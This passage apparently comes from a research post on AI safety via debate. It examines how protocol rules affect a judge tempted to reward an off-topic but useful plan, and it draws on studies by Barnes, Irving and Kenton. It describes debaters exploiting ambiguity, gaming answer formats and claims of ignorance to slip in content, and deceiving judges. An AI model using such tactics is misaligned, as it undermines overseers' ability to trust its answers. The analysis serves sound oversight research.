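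This goes on until no challenged objection remains or the debate reaches its maximum depth. The judge then decides the final round, and its winner wins the whole debate. In their example, a dispute about whether there are eight or nine primes up to 20 ends with the judge deciding whether there are one or two primes between 5 and 10.

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest. The judge can then accept whatever both debaters agree on, and should vote against anyone who has clearly lied. The assumption may be false, but they argue that this doesn't matter for optimal play as long as an honest debater beats a dishonest one. They are less sure about its effect on training, because two dishonest debaters may have no reason to become slightly more honest.

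These rules probably raise *c*. A judge who wants to reward Bob for a plan he offered three rounds ago may have to declare, falsely, that there are two primes between 5 and 10. Most people would find that harder than calling the plan a better answer. If the judge doesn't know which debater offered the plan, they can't use their vote to reward that debater, and the expected value of *F* is the same whoever wins.

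But Barnes and colleagues let the judge read earlier rounds, because a claim can be ambiguous on its own. In one of their physics debates, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air bubble inside it, and the dishonest debater switched between the two. Hiding the earlier rounds to protect the judge from the plan would make this trick easier. They address ambiguity with cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know how the argument later developed, and quote the answer to the judge. These quotations might let designers show the judge less of the transcript.

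The rules also allow a judge to reward the plan without losing any *c*. The judge decides whether a claim together with an objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. If Bob claims that one o'clock is the best time for lunch and Alice objects that the building is on fire, her objection makes the claim more helpful. By the same test, attaching a plan for averting catastrophe to "2 + 2 = 4" makes that claim more helpful too.

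Requiring an objection to contest the claim would close this gap. The commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposes a similar rule to stop debaters from saving their best arguments for the last speech. Each new argument would have to answer a new development, and developers would prompt or train the judge to ignore any that didn't. A human judge who wanted the plan could waive such a rule as easily as the original instruction, so the rule would help most when the judge is a model.

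Developers could also split "accurate and helpful" into two votes. Suppose the accuracy vote decides 70% of the reward and the helpfulness vote 30%. When Alice answers "4" and Bob offers only the plan, an honest judge gives Alice 0.7 and Bob 0.3, so debaters learn to answer the question first and add the plan if they have room. If users also see whichever answer wins the helpfulness vote, the judge no longer has to misreport accuracy to get the plan to them, and *O* no longer affects the accuracy vote. *F* remains, because calling the plan accurate would still raise Bob's reward from 0.3 to 1.

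### Fixing the possible answers

The plan can't win as an answer if debaters may only answer yes or no, or choose from a list. Collman notes that a judge could still vote for the wrong option because of its consequences, but he thinks the restriction removes the problem in practice.

It works less well if debaters can argue in free text. Bob could defend "5" as the answer to 2 + 2 and fill his speeches with the plan, and a vote for "5" would reward him for the plan. But the judge would have to endorse a plain falsehood, and judges trying to work out whether Bob was right would probably miss most of the plan.

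Under this restriction, open questions can take many debates to answer. Twenty yes-or-no debates can distinguish about a million possible answers, enough to name a city. But an arbitrary answer of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 bits, and therefore up to 8,000 debates. Collman worries that people would abandon such a slow system for a less safe one, though he would still consider the slow one if nothing else were safe.

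Experimenters have mostly gone further and told each debater which answer to defend. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, one debater was always assigned the correct answer, so that the researchers could measure whether judges could find it. They scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability each judge gave to the answer marked correct, with a small deduction for each extra round. A judge who was 99% sure of the right answer but reported 1% would score about 6.6 points lower than by reporting honestly. The average score in debates between people was −0.89. The judges' hourly pay didn't depend on their scores, so *c* was mainly a lower place on a leaderboard.

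Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used two-choice questions from nine datasets, with AI models as debaters and judges. They also studied open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other has to defend the alternative. They asked the model each question directly to find its preference, then selected the existing debates in which it had defended that answer. Judges were much better at noticing the model's wrong choices in open debate than when it argued without an opponent, but slightly worse at recognising its right ones.

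In open debate, one debater still chooses between only two answers to the question, and the other has no choice. Kenton and colleagues suggest that future work should let both choose freely, even if they choose the same answer. They also didn't train the debaters on the verdicts, so *F* was zero. Their design, like those with assigned answers, doesn't test what debaters would say if they could give any answer.

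### When a non-answer should win

Some questions have no good direct answer. If someone asks which of two medicines to take for an illness they don't have, the most helpful reply is that they don't have it. A system that can only name one of the medicines can't give that reply. Collman cites mistaken questions as a case where restricting the answers could be unsafe.

Faulty questions turn up even in carefully filtered datasets. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 13% of the debates that judges got wrong involved a question with a false assumption or an official answer that was plainly wrong. The judges had to guess what the question's writer had in mind, and the researchers point out that this won't work for a system that answers real users. The right reading of a faulty question then depends on the user's situation and reasons for asking, so debaters may have to check with the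 user before committing to an answer. The researchers also warn that debaters could exploit this by talking the judge into a reading that works against the judge's own interests.

An instruction could make an exception for mistaken questions without allowing every useful reply. For example, it could tell the judge to pick the best direct answer unless a debater shows that any direct answer would be false or misleading. The correction about the illness would qualify for this exception, and the fire report probably would too, since nobody will be eating lunch in that building at one o'clock. Bob's plan would not qualify, because "4" is neither false nor misleading, so a vote for the plan would still incur the loss *c*.

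A debater may also have to say that it doesn't know. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a claim of ignorance only when it is justified, since otherwise "I don't know" would win every debate. In their holiday example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with confidence. To beat her, Bob has to convince the judge that Bali has an advantage that nothing about Alaska offsets.

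They give a cleaner example with a game that may be too long to resolve in a debate of 100 moves. Alice says it is too long, and she and Bob play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. Bob refutes her if he wins within 100 moves. Otherwise, she has shown that the result depends on moves the debate can't reach.

A holiday debate has no such test, so the judge has to decide how much doubt is reasonable. Debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can be certain of anything. Irving and colleagues say that developers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance too often. Developers might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent couldn't win by pointing that out.

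The Anthropic update allows a debate to end undecided when neither side makes a complete and convincing case, so the judge doesn't have to back a guess. But if an undecided debate gives both sides the same reward, a debater who admits ignorance does no better than an opponent who guesses, and so has less reason to be candid than under the 2018 rule.

Rewarding justified ignorance also gives Bob a new way to include his plan. Suppose a good direct answer to a hard question would take 600 of his 1,000 characters. If he can show in 200 that nobody knows the answer, he has 800 left for the plan instead of 400, and the judge can vote for him without breaking the instruction. Alice can stop him by giving the answer he says nobody has, if she knows it and has enough space to defend it.
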